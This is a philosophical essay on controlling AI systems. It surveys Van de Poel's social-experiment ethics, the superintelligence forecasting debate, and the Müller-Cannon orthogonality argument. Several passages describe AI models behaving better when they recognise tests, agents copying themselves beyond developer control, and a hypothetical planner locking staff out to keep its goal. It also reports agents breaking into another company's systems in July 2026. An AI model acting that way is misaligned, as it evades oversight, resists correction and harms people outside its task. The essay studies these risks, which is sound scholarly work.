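Rules written in advance cannot cover effects that nobody foresees. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* explains that Van de Poel regards a technology's introduction as an experiment on society, because people learn about many of its risks only afterwards. TU Delft's *New Technologies as Social Experiments* mentions nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear energy as technologies whose introduction involves such unknowns. Van de Poel thinks it is better to ask whether the experiment is acceptable than whether the technology is. His article *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* adapts principles from medical ethics, which require researchers to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. The resulting conditions are duties that a weightier moral reason can override, and he expects them to improve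 with experience.

People must be able to end an experiment. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, points out that the term "experiment" implies that society can stop or adjust a technology, or that people can withdraw, if the results are unacceptable. Stopping is easier in the gradual trials that Umbrello and van de Poel recommended.

The comparison with a laboratory is imperfect. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a collection of articles on the subject, reports Kroes's argument that control loses its standard meaning when the experiment concerns a sociotechnical system. A city trying out a model for screening benefit claims can't keep everything else the same, as a chemist can when changing one ingredient. In the same collection, Viola Schiaffonati distinguishes control that depends on anticipating problems from control that people exercise once a technology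 is in use. Van de Poel's proposal relies heavily on the second kind.

Learning systems add a difficulty because they can keep changing during the experiment. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, attributes unintended consequences to carelessness, to unavoidable ignorance, and to events and choices that are still open when designers finish their work. Better design mainly reduces carelessness. Some researchers want to build moral reasoning into machines, an approach called machine ethics. Van de Poel objects that artificial moral intelligence is still far off and that the added complexity could produce more surprises.

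Van de Poel instead proposes *meta-values*, which govern how a system may change. Fairness is a value for the city's benefits model, while reversibility is a meta-value because it requires that the city be able to return to last year's model if this year's is biased. The city therefore has to store earlier versions. It also needs transparency about how the model changed, or the same fault may return. His other meta-values include adaptability and accountability. He wants designers to make the meta-values unchangeable, while the meaning of fairness can vary with time and place.

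He also wants designers to let people intervene in learning systems. Engineers often make products safer by restricting what users can do, as with a chainsaw that runs only if the user holds it with both hands. He accepts this for chainsaws, but a learning system can't be corrected if nobody can interfere with it.

Whether a meta-value can be unchangeable depends on whether designers build it into the model or into the systems around it. Engineers can keep copies of a model on a computer it cannot reach and let only certain staff restore them, an arrangement that stays in place however the model changes. If a model has only learned to accept correction, further training could weaken that disposition, as it could weaken honesty. Van de Poel's idea of hard constraints fits the stored copies well, but he does not explain how to make a learned disposition permanent.

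### Why people want control

Sven Nyholm, then at Utrecht University, questioned most writers' assumption about the control problem that more control is better. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm 2022) treats control as a matter of degree. How much control we have over a thing depends on whether it follows our values or instructions, and on how well we can understand, monitor, intervene in, and change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in bad weather, while people may control an AI system in a laboratory but not in ordinary use. Several people may each have part of the control while nobody has enough of it, as happened with the driver who trusted the advertising.

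People value control over AI mostly as a means to safety, but too much control can make it less safe. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a car that obeys every spoken order stops in the middle of a motorway when a passenger tells it to. Some forms of control also seem good or bad in themselves. Philosophers have often admired self-control as a virtue or as part of human dignity, while nearly everyone condemns one person's complete control over another.

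Nyholm applies both judgements to AI. If a hospital's AI system extends what its staff do, keeping it under control is a form of self-control and may be good in itself. Wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being can symbolise the mastery of one person over another, even if the robot has no mind. Nyholm doubts that robots will have humanlike minds, but if one did, giving up control of it might be dangerous and keeping control might be wrong. He recommends against building humanoid robots without a very strong reason.

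The argument about self-control is least helpful for the systems that people are most likely to lose control of. An AI system extends its users' agency only to the extent that it pursues their goals, and AI-safety researchers worry most about systems that may not pursue them. Safety is still the main reason to want control over those systems. Nyholm does not deny this, and he adds a useful warning that a safe arrangement could still be morally objectionable.

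### Tests that a system can recognise

The 2018 definition requires a system to respond to reasons *demonstrably and verifiably*, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also calls for verifiable results. Engineers check whether a system responds to reasons by changing the situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it should. They could expose the wolf program's flaw by showing it a husky in the snow, because the program treats a test photograph like any other.

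In 2025 researchers reported that leading language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that in some experiments models behaved better when they classified the situation as a test. Training may have rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests, so that models came to rely on signs of a test as the wolf program relied on snow. This would explain the difference without assuming that the models intend to deceive.

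Suppose a company stages 1,000 situations in which an agent could finish its task by ignoring an instruction to stop, and the agent stops every time. It may be responding to the instruction or to signs that the situation is staged. Another 9,000 situations of the same kind would not show which. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. But if the measured rate applies only to tests, the company cannot tell whether the agent meets any threshold in real use.

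Even if the agent is responding to the right reasons, it fails the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote it, because the company cannot demonstrate that it is. Tracing is in doubt too, since nobody may be able to understand what the agent will do outside the tests. This verdict seems right, but the definition does not tell the company how to change it. Engineers can make tests more realistic, monitor ordinary use or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. The inspections that Baum and colleagues recommend would reveal harms that leave a trace in the records. The agent's justifications are weaker evidence, because it may also write them differently when it expects someone to check.

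### Mistakes that society cannot undo

Van de Poel's experimental approach allows for failures that tests miss, as long as people can stop the experiment and recover. In a footnote he says that he requires only the evolution of the system itself to be reversible, and that requiring this of every consequence of AI would be unrealistic. The city can restore last year's model and compensate a family that went without benefits for months, but it cannot undo what the family went through. If an agent has published thousands of people's medical records, restoring an earlier version of the agent does not make those records private again. If it has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control, the new version may keep running there after the developer restores the old one.

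Small steps help only if a small trial produces a small version of the harm. A drug that damages the liver will often do so in some of its early patients. But a system that cannot prevent its own shutdown will pass every trial that checks whether it does, and passing is little evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. If the harm first appears in a system that can prevent people from withdrawing it, they may have no chance to use what they have learned.

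Van de Poel's approach does not have to approve such an experiment. The condition that people may experiment only with what they can stop counts against releasing a system whose makers are unsure they could stop it. This objection does not depend on predicting when such systems will arrive. But his conditions are duties that weightier moral reasons can override, so a government could argue that the expected medical benefits justified the risk. To block that argument, he would have to treat the ability to stop as a condition that no benefit can outweigh when a mistake might end society.

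## The case for setting superintelligence scenarios aside

Van de Poel would need such a condition only if AI might end society. The scenarios in which it does usually involve *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Many philosophers of technology think they should not organise their work around such scenarios. Some of those discussed here doubt that anyone can foresee superintelligence, and others object to how talking about it affects ethics and politics. They do not try to prove that it is impossible.

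### Ihde's idols

Don Ihde explained his doubts in *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, a late-2000s essay for Metanexus about transhumanists, who hope technology will free people from their biological limits. Hans Moravec, for example, expected people to download their minds into computers, and Ray Kurzweil forecast an age of intelligent machines. Francis Bacon had warned seventeenth-century scientists against four "idols", or sources of error, and Ihde proposed four new ones.

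The idol of *Paradise* is the wish for a technology without drawbacks. Ihde calls this magical thinking, because a magic potion does what the drinker wants and nothing else. Enthusiasts once promised almost free nuclear power and left out the cost of safety, security and storing waste for hundreds of thousands of years. The idol of *Intelligent Design* is the belief that inventors simply carry out a plan. Leonardo da Vinci modelled his flying machines on birds, but powered flight succeeded in 1903 with bicycle parts, fixed wings and a small engine. The idol of the *Cyborg* is the dream of a machine that merges perfectly with the body. Ihde's counterexamples are artificial hips, which wear out, and his own hearing aids, which did not work properly in a noisy bar.

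The idol of *Prediction* matters most for AI. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible in 1895, and atomic-age forecasters promised a car that would go 500,000 miles without refuelling. Ihde also cites the historian David Nye, who described a survey of 1,500 predictions from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which came true. Those predictions concerned only what people would invent. Uses are harder to foresee, because technologies are multistable. According to Ihde, the designers of the early internet gave it no centre so that a nuclear attack could not disable it. The missing centre later made it hard to police what people did online, which even someone who understood the design perfectly in 1975 could not have deduced from it.

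Forecasters' poor record is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, such as a timetable for downloading minds, but a poor reason to ignore a danger. Some of the failed forecasts were sceptical ones, including Kelvin's and that of the head of a computer company, whom Ihde quotes as saying in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home. If forecasters err in both directions, their record gives no reason to expect the harmless outcome. Ihde also reports the objection that one in three is quite a good score, and he replies that a tossed coin does better. But a coin has only two sides, while a forecaster who names a particular future invention can be wrong in countless ways. Flood warnings would still be worth heeding if only a third of them came true.

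Ihde himself did not find unpredictability reassuring. He worried about unintended consequences and what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", failures built into complex systems. Someone who fears that a powerful AI system will behave in ways its makers never planned could quote him in support.

Ihde's last example is the 1997 chess match in which an IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ihde argued that Kasparov had lost to a group of people with a machine, rather than to a machine alone, because programmers had written the software and adjusted it between games. He thought people would be replaced only if they were stupid enough to worship their own idols. He was right about the match, but later programs beat grandmasters without anyone adjusting them between games. People's share of the work can shrink, and Ihde's description offers no way to measure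 how much of it is left.

*H+: True Transhumanism*, a reply on the same website, complained that Ihde was attacking transhumanists "who barely exist (if at all)". The complaint is partly fair. Ihde names Moravec and Kurzweil but spends more time on asbestos, atomic cars and breast implants than on their reasons for expecting intelligent machines.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, raised a different objection, which would hold even if forecasts improved. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised ethicists who debated what nanotechnology might do to human nature. He argued that they relied on sentences that begin with a possibility and end with a demand. One of his examples is that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change the criminal law so that it can hold them responsible. Someone who argues this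 way starts with something that may happen, then treats it as already on its way and calls on legislators to act.

Nordmann calls this "foreshortening of the conditional", and he thinks it can turn a fair question into a threat. If doctors could conquer ageing, it would make sense to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts treat the condition as already met and tell people who doubt the research today that they are accomplices to killing.

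Trends on a graph help people to skip the question of whether a predicted technology is possible. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop, which record that in 2002 paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. Four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. At this rate, according to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling words by concentrating hard was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute through implanted electrodes, a little under half the speed of conversation. The device decoded her attempts to speak, so Nordmann was right about what such machines read. But the forecast he ridiculed was not absurd, although progress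 was slower than it predicted.

Nordmann also criticized Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring superintelligence into academic debate. In 2006 Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating both outcomes as equally probable because neither was certain, and compared this to the creationist argument that evolution is unproven too. The comparison is unfair because Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility and did not say how likely it was, though this also gave them no idea how much of their time it deserved.

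Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource and thinks ethicists who devote it to incredible futures neglect what is already happening. While they were discussing mind-reading machines, surgeons were treating tremors and depression with electrodes that could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann does not measure this trade-off, however. A frightening scenario might also attract people who would otherwise never have thought about the ethics of technology, and some of them might then study the ethics of these electrodes.

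Nordmann, who was not part of the Dutch school, had allies in it. In 2009 he and Arie Rip of Twente published a piece in *Nature Nanotechnology*. According to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), they said that ethicists tended to play along with the grand visions of a technology's promoters when they should have questioned the promises. Swierstra and Rip (2007), in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, had already listed the arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears. Ethicists can use such a list to prepare for a debate without forecasting the technology.

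### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, whether or not it is current or likely. If ethicists discussed only current issues, she thought, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where their research was heading. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

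A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as an accident that is certain to kill 8 million. A government that would do a great deal to prevent the second accident needs a reason for doing nothing about the first.

Nordmann could ask where the 1 in 1,000 came from. If someone prefers 1 in a million, the expected death toll falls to 8,000, and it is hard to say what observation would decide between the two figures. Roache's principle works well for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. With superintelligence, if the imagined outcome is terrible enough, almost any guess at its probability can seem to settle the matter. Yet a government that ignores the danger because nobody can calculate it is in practice treating the probability as zero, and it has no evidence for that figure either. Roache is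 more convincing on whether to consider unlikely catastrophes, but Nordmann's demand for evidence becomes more important when somebody has to decide how much to give up to prevent one.

Armin Grunwald later took a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he calls it explorative philosophy and denies that it is ever applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation more warmly, arguing from the history of environmental ethics that it lets people raise questions and notice values that they would otherwise miss. Grunwald's distinction would allow a philosopher to explore what controlling a superintelligence could mean without telling a ministry what to do. The distinction is less suitable once a company announces plans to build a superintelligence, because the ministry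 then needs advice.

Nordmann's test handles that case better than his reputation suggests. He doesn't object to improbable thought experiments as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also says that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underpins research being funded now. Ethicists should then ask how credible the vision is, which acknowledged problem it would solve and why people should accept it. Several AI companies openly pursue systems that would surpass people and spend enormous sums on them. By Nordmann's test, a philosopher may therefore examine superintelligence as a project with investors and deadlines, but may not assume that it will arrive.

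### The review of 81 papers

Nordmann chose his own examples, so a reader might suspect he picked the worst. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the literature on AI and existential risk more systematically. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, and found 233 contributions. They removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They noted how it defined AI and handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

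They found much that Nordmann would have objected to. A considerable proportion of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining how that would happen. Probability estimates were very common. One author put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) within the next few years at 5 per cent. Two others speculated that systems built on language models could bring the risk of an existential catastrophe down to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make guesses look precise. Their most telling result is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres or politics on which any future AI depends. Papers that never ask what a superintelligence would need in order to exist skip Nordmann's "if". David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that physical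 limits and falling research productivity would slow the growth of machine intelligence.

The evidence is weaker than the number 81 suggests. Bareis and colleagues write of "many" papers and "a considerable proportion" but give hardly any counts, so readers cannot tell whether machine sentience appears in ten papers or forty. They were also looking for dramatic rhetoric and omissions, but they report Thorstad's sceptical premises without testing them in the same way.

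The choice of papers raises a bigger problem. The search relied on phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". An engineer who has caught a model tampering with its tests can publish the finding without using any of them, and much of that research appears outside the two databases. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss publications and viewpoints. Their sample does include Leonard Dung's *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, which starts from existing systems, but they quote it for its list of the abilities a dangerous AI would need and do not discuss the cases.

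They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. That goes too far because, as with Mumford's prophecies, bad arguments for a catastrophe do not make it unlikely. Their review is good evidence that many academic authors had argued badly for existential risk by 2024, and a policymaker should discount those papers.

### Accompanying technology

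In Verbeek's theory, technologies help to form people's moral standards, so nobody can judge technology from outside it. He therefore recommends that ethicists *accompany* a technology while people develop and use it, an idea he took from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. This is his reason for setting superintelligence scenarios aside, and it does not depend on how probable they are.

There is also a practical case for setting superintelligence scenarios aside. Philosophers who debate whether smartphones are good for humanity leave it to others to decide how often a phone interrupts its owner, but if they joined the design team they might be able to reduce the interruptions. Nobody can accompany a superintelligence in this way, because none exists.

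Verbeek and Daniël Tijink, of the Dutch digital-society platform ECP, turned the idea into a workshop procedure called guidance ethics. Suppose the dizzy patient's doctor holds a workshop about the software that sorts messages by urgency. In the first stage, the participants learn what the software does and how the practice would use it. In the second, they discuss whom it affects, what the effects might be and which values are at stake. A receptionist may look forward to fewer angry telephone calls, while an elderly patient may fear that the software will misinterpret his message. In the third stage, the participants propose changes to the technology, its surroundings and how people use it. They might ask the supplier to add a question about fainting that patients answer before the software ranks their message, arrange for a nurse to read the lowest-ranked messages every afternoon, and teach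 patients what to put in a message.

This is a sensible exercise, and it gives every participant something to do afterwards, which a vote for or against AI in medicine would not have done. But the organisers decided beforehand to ask how to use the software, not whether to use it. Participants may still conclude that the practice should do without it, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to consider this, and the doctor has probably bought the software already. Nobody in the room can settle whether anyone should have trained the language model inside it.

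The company that trains the model could hold its own workshop. In the second stage, an engineer might say that the company may be unable to stop the next version. The third stage would then produce ideas for changing the technology, its surroundings or its users, such as better monitoring, a more secure building and extra staff training. "Don't build it" fits none of these categories, so it would come up only if somebody insisted. The method could easily include it as a fourth kind of option, if someone with the authority to choose it attended the workshop.

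People can refuse a technology even if, as Verbeek holds, they have no standpoint outside technology. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle, and the diplomats did not need such a standpoint to do it. Nordmann also begins from people's present situation, which he thinks is the only starting point they have. He says they can still ask why they should accept a promised technology at all.

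Verbeek might answer that the ban was a way of guiding lasers, since armies may still use them to measure distances. But if guidance can include prohibition, preferring guidance is no reason to stop asking whether to build something.

### Coeckelbergh against the prophets

Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher who worked at Twente before he moved to Vienna, has said that people must regain control from the "tech bros" rather than from AI. He said this in an interview with the Spanish journalist Carlos del Castillo, *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* (2026) ("The philosopher who advises the UN on AI"). Coeckelbergh is one of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Belgian philosopher*, a page from the UN information centre UNRIC.

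The interview took place after people in the AI industry had warned that the technology might kill everyone before 2030. In the version published by elDiarioAR, Coeckelbergh says that there are undoubtedly technical problems with systems that do not respect the limits people set for them, and that the panel works on these problems. He was struck that the big technology companies presented them as the beginning of the end of the world. He thinks this apocalyptic talk is itself a problem, perhaps a bigger one than the software's present technical limitations. The industry's leaders describe AI as if its path were predestined and nobody could intervene, which he regards as a marketing strategy.

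Blu Radio's *Bill Gates y expertos advierten sobre riesgos éticos y concentración de poder* reports the further argument that by treating AI as an apocalyptic force, companies set themselves up as the only "prophets" who understand it, which attracts investment and protects them from outside questions. Coeckelbergh opposes a ban on the technology and wants international regulation, though he recognizes that the United States is reluctant to give up any sovereignty. He would rather discuss concrete problems such as the military use of AI, and he sees the future of AI as a political question about how power is distributed.

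His objection fits an executive who predicts disaster and goes on building, but not everyone who fears disaster. The signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training assumed that people could intervene, or they would have had no reason to sign it. A motive also does not settle whether a warning is true, since a locksmith who profits from the fear of burglary can still be right about the risk.

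Coeckelbergh's two kinds of control are also hard to separate. If a company cannot stop its own system, a parliament that takes power away from the company will not be able to stop it either. Even if the company can, the public still has reason to ask who gives the order. His colleagues on the panel seem to want both questions discussed. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as elDiarioAR describes it, lists the danger of losing control of AI alongside secrecy in its development and growing inequality. *Regular la IA, el otro gran desafío que impulsa la ONU* (2026) also includes a "superintelligence" that is hard to control among the threats the panel has warned about.

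### After the first harms

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators can now study AI systems that overstep their limits, and this affects the four positions differently.

Nordmann's argument loses the most force, by his own standard. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it. They did not have to assume a scientific breakthrough, and he remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. Ethicists who work on AI agents that break out of tests are also dealing with the present, and can't be accused of squandering their concern on an incredible future. But an ethicist who moves from these incidents to extinction without further argument is still foreshortening the conditional.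 Climate scientists have a physical model that connects today's emissions with later temperatures, and no comparable model connects these incidents with an AI that nobody can ever stop.

Ihde expected complex technologies to produce accidents, so the incident would have surprised him less than most people. It does not improve anyone's forecasts, so his case against timetables stands. But it makes his essay harder to use as a reason for waiting.

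Coeckelbergh had already granted that such problems exist. His suspicion of marketing is now weaker in cases that outsiders have been able to investigate, because the evidence of danger no longer comes only from a company with something to sell. His complaint about fatalism is as strong as before, and an observed failure even supports it, since it is a fault engineers can correct rather than an inevitable outcome.

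No incident could refute Verbeek's premise about where moral standards come from. But guidance ethics, like Van de Poel's social experiments, works best while people can still make adjustments. An agent that has left its test environment may already have harmed people who never agreed to take part.

In a footnote, Nordmann discusses another conditional: if current warming continues, the Netherlands will be submerged within decades. He approves of it because it led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could do anything about it. Philosophers and engineers can ask the same about AI agents. They can find out whether more capable agents overstep their limits more or less often, and which safeguards help, without first agreeing whether superintelligence will ever exist.

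## The argument for existential risk as examined at Eindhoven

Vincent Müller, who held the Eindhoven chair, and Michael Cannon, who was working under his supervision, supposed that superintelligence might exist and asked whether humanity would then be in danger. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), published in the journal *Ratio*, they reconstructed the usual argument for existential risk from AI and concluded that it fails. Their article is probably the most direct treatment of the argument to come out of the Dutch departments.

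### Two premises

In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises:

- *The singularity claim*: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
- *The orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The singularity claim goes back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip people and could be expected to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how they might get so far ahead. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call the arrival of superintelligence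 the *singularity*.

The orthogonality thesis comes from a 2012 article by Nick Bostrom, in a journal issue that Müller edited. It holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. A weak chess program and a strong one, for example, both aim at checkmate. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only *final* goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything into paperclips, including people. The argument for existential risk needs this thesis as its second premise because a superintelligence that was certain to be good would not be a threat, even if nobody could control it.

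### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have, and a superintelligence has much more of it. In the orthogonality thesis it means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

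They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. They think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better ways to spend a life, and a superintelligence ought to be at least as capable of this.

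If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays at a superhuman level but is not dangerous, because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the "frame" of the game and work out that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Once a system can widen its frame as the general does, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

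### A planner that keeps its goal

Suppose a city gives a planning system the single goal of minimizing the total delay of its trams. The delay is 600 minutes a day, and the system reduces it to 200 by adjusting signals and timetables. It has information only about tracks, signals and trams. It might make trams skip busy stops, because boarding takes time, but the staff would notice and forbid it.

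Now suppose the city gives the system much broader knowledge, including of the staff and its own computers. The system works out that trams that never leave the depot are never late. It predicts that the staff would reverse its decision to cancel the trams, and plans to lock them out of the control room. According to Müller and Cannon, nobody has given a good reason to expect such a system. They argue that if it can work out what the staff would do and why, it should also be able to work out that trams exist to carry people, and to reconsider its goal.

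Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, replied within two months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing that goal with an alternative, and the standard it has is its present goal. The tram system can compare keeping its goal with adopting the goal of carrying as many passengers as possible. If it keeps its goal, there will be no delays, whereas if it changes, the trams will run again, 200 minutes late. By its own standard it should keep the goal, although it understands why the city would prefer the other one. It would choose differently only if it already gave some weight to passengers.

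This answers the question about where reflection stops. Reflection need not stop anywhere, because a system can have a thought without acting on it. Müller and Cannon had listed thoughts that defenders of the argument seem to think a vastly improved Go program could not have, among them that some things matter more than winning at Go. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. His superintelligent Go player can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, but it will reject the statement if "utility" means games won. This reply overlooks that the statement was plainly meant morally. His better reply is that the program could accept a moral statement, for instance that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and still have no reason to care.

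*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, describes cases in which an AI may have a reason to change its final goal. In an example from Häggström's reply, a more powerful AI promises a paperclip maximiser an enormous heap of paperclips if it switches its goal to nature conservation, and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because this will produce more paperclips. Such bargains are counterexamples to a strong version of orthogonality, which holds that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. They are not evidence that a superintelligence would reason its way to kindness.

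### What would have to be true about morality

Häggström identifies three assumptions that together would justify the optimistic view: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three hold. But he admits that his own case for stable goals assumes at least one of them is false, which makes his reasoning partly circular.

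Even all three would not guarantee human survival. If objective morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human beings with an arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate that view.

Because nobody can be certain of the three assumptions, Häggström concludes that some risk remains. This is a weak conclusion, since a probability of one in a billion would satisfy it. He says in a footnote that he means something nearer 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but gives his reasons for that figure in a separate book.

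Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024) concentrates on the last of the three assumptions. Some people, whom philosophers call amoralists, may understand morality very well, and could even write excellent papers on ethics, without feeling any inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists hold that sincere moral judgements always motivate, so they deny that amoralists make such judgements. Dung points out that this is not reassuring, because a superintelligence could still call killing wrong and then kill everyone. Internalists would conclude only that its judgement was insincere.

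Müller and Cannon had considered moral insight without moral motivation, and admitted that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They replied by asking whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But the tram system has motivation, in the sense of a goal that directs its behaviour, and lacks only moral motivation. They do not address this difference.

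Their best evidence is that people revise their goals. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. In a plain-language summary, Dung adds that a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because he might then change sides. Neither suggestion fully explains why a person abandons an ambition or a religion. Dung also allows that humans and machines may differ here, which is plausible, but then human behaviour is poor evidence for or against machines revising their goals.

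### The exchange with readers

Müller and Cannon also asked for criticism on an online forum where people had long discussed the dangers of AI. One reader objected that few of those who worry about superintelligence think it is certain to escape control, and that the possibility is enough to make it a risk. They called this objection important and said that the argument might then take a different form.

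The philosophers interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. Another reader answered that, under the thesis, an agent can consider anything but need not be moved by it. The reader was right, because Bostrom's thesis is about which final goals an agent can have, not which thoughts it can have.

During the exchange, the philosophers restated the argument as the claim that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk. This version ascribes both superintelligence and the capacity for any goals to one system, so the meaning of "intelligence" cannot shift between premises. The philosophers still doubted that a single system could have both properties. This doubt is reasonable, but it is about how minds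 work and no longer about whether the argument is logically sound. They also admitted that they had no theory of goals to support it.

The charge of equivocation therefore fails. A system could be general enough to outwit its operators and still judge every plan, including a plan to change its goal, by the goal it already has. But the two philosophers reasonably asked their critics for an account of instrumental intelligence in the machines that engineers are actually building, not only in the theory of rational choice. The tram system is simple because it has a single goal that somebody wrote down. A language model's goals, if it has any, come from training, and they may be numerous, vague or inconsistent.

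Dung offers part of such an account. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a reward that engineers specify, and they can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by skilfully moving in endless circles, which serves no useful purpose. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward they like to teach a system to handle a wide range of real tasks. If learning such abilities requires certain goals, intelligence would, after all, limit which goals a system can have.

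The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always involves values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can develop without values, but a creature whose values centre on its own survival could still be dangerous.

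### Risk without superintelligence

Even if the charge had succeeded, it would have removed only part of the danger. Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, perhaps amounting to a catastrophic risk. They say the control problem would then take "a very different shape", but they don't describe that shape. They also say that they could be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

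Many people still base their case for existential risk on superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, traces the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity through 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers. One step in the reasoning is that most possible goals leave no place for humans. The orthogonality thesis does not establish this, and even if that step is true, it does not show how often training produces such goals.

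Other recent versions of the argument rest on weaker assumptions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that power is useful for so many goals that capable agents will tend to seek it. Arguing from that claim to catastrophe requires only a modest form of orthogonality, that training a very capable system does not *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare. This could be true even if many intelligent agents did revise their goals. The argument then depends mainly on whether agents would seek power, and how much.

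An AI system also does not have to be superintelligent to overpower people. Dung notes that superiority in a few strategically important fields might be enough, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "Superintelligence Is Required" among the objections it answers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent. They widened the frame of their task far enough to attack another company, and whatever capacity for moral reflection they had did not stop them.

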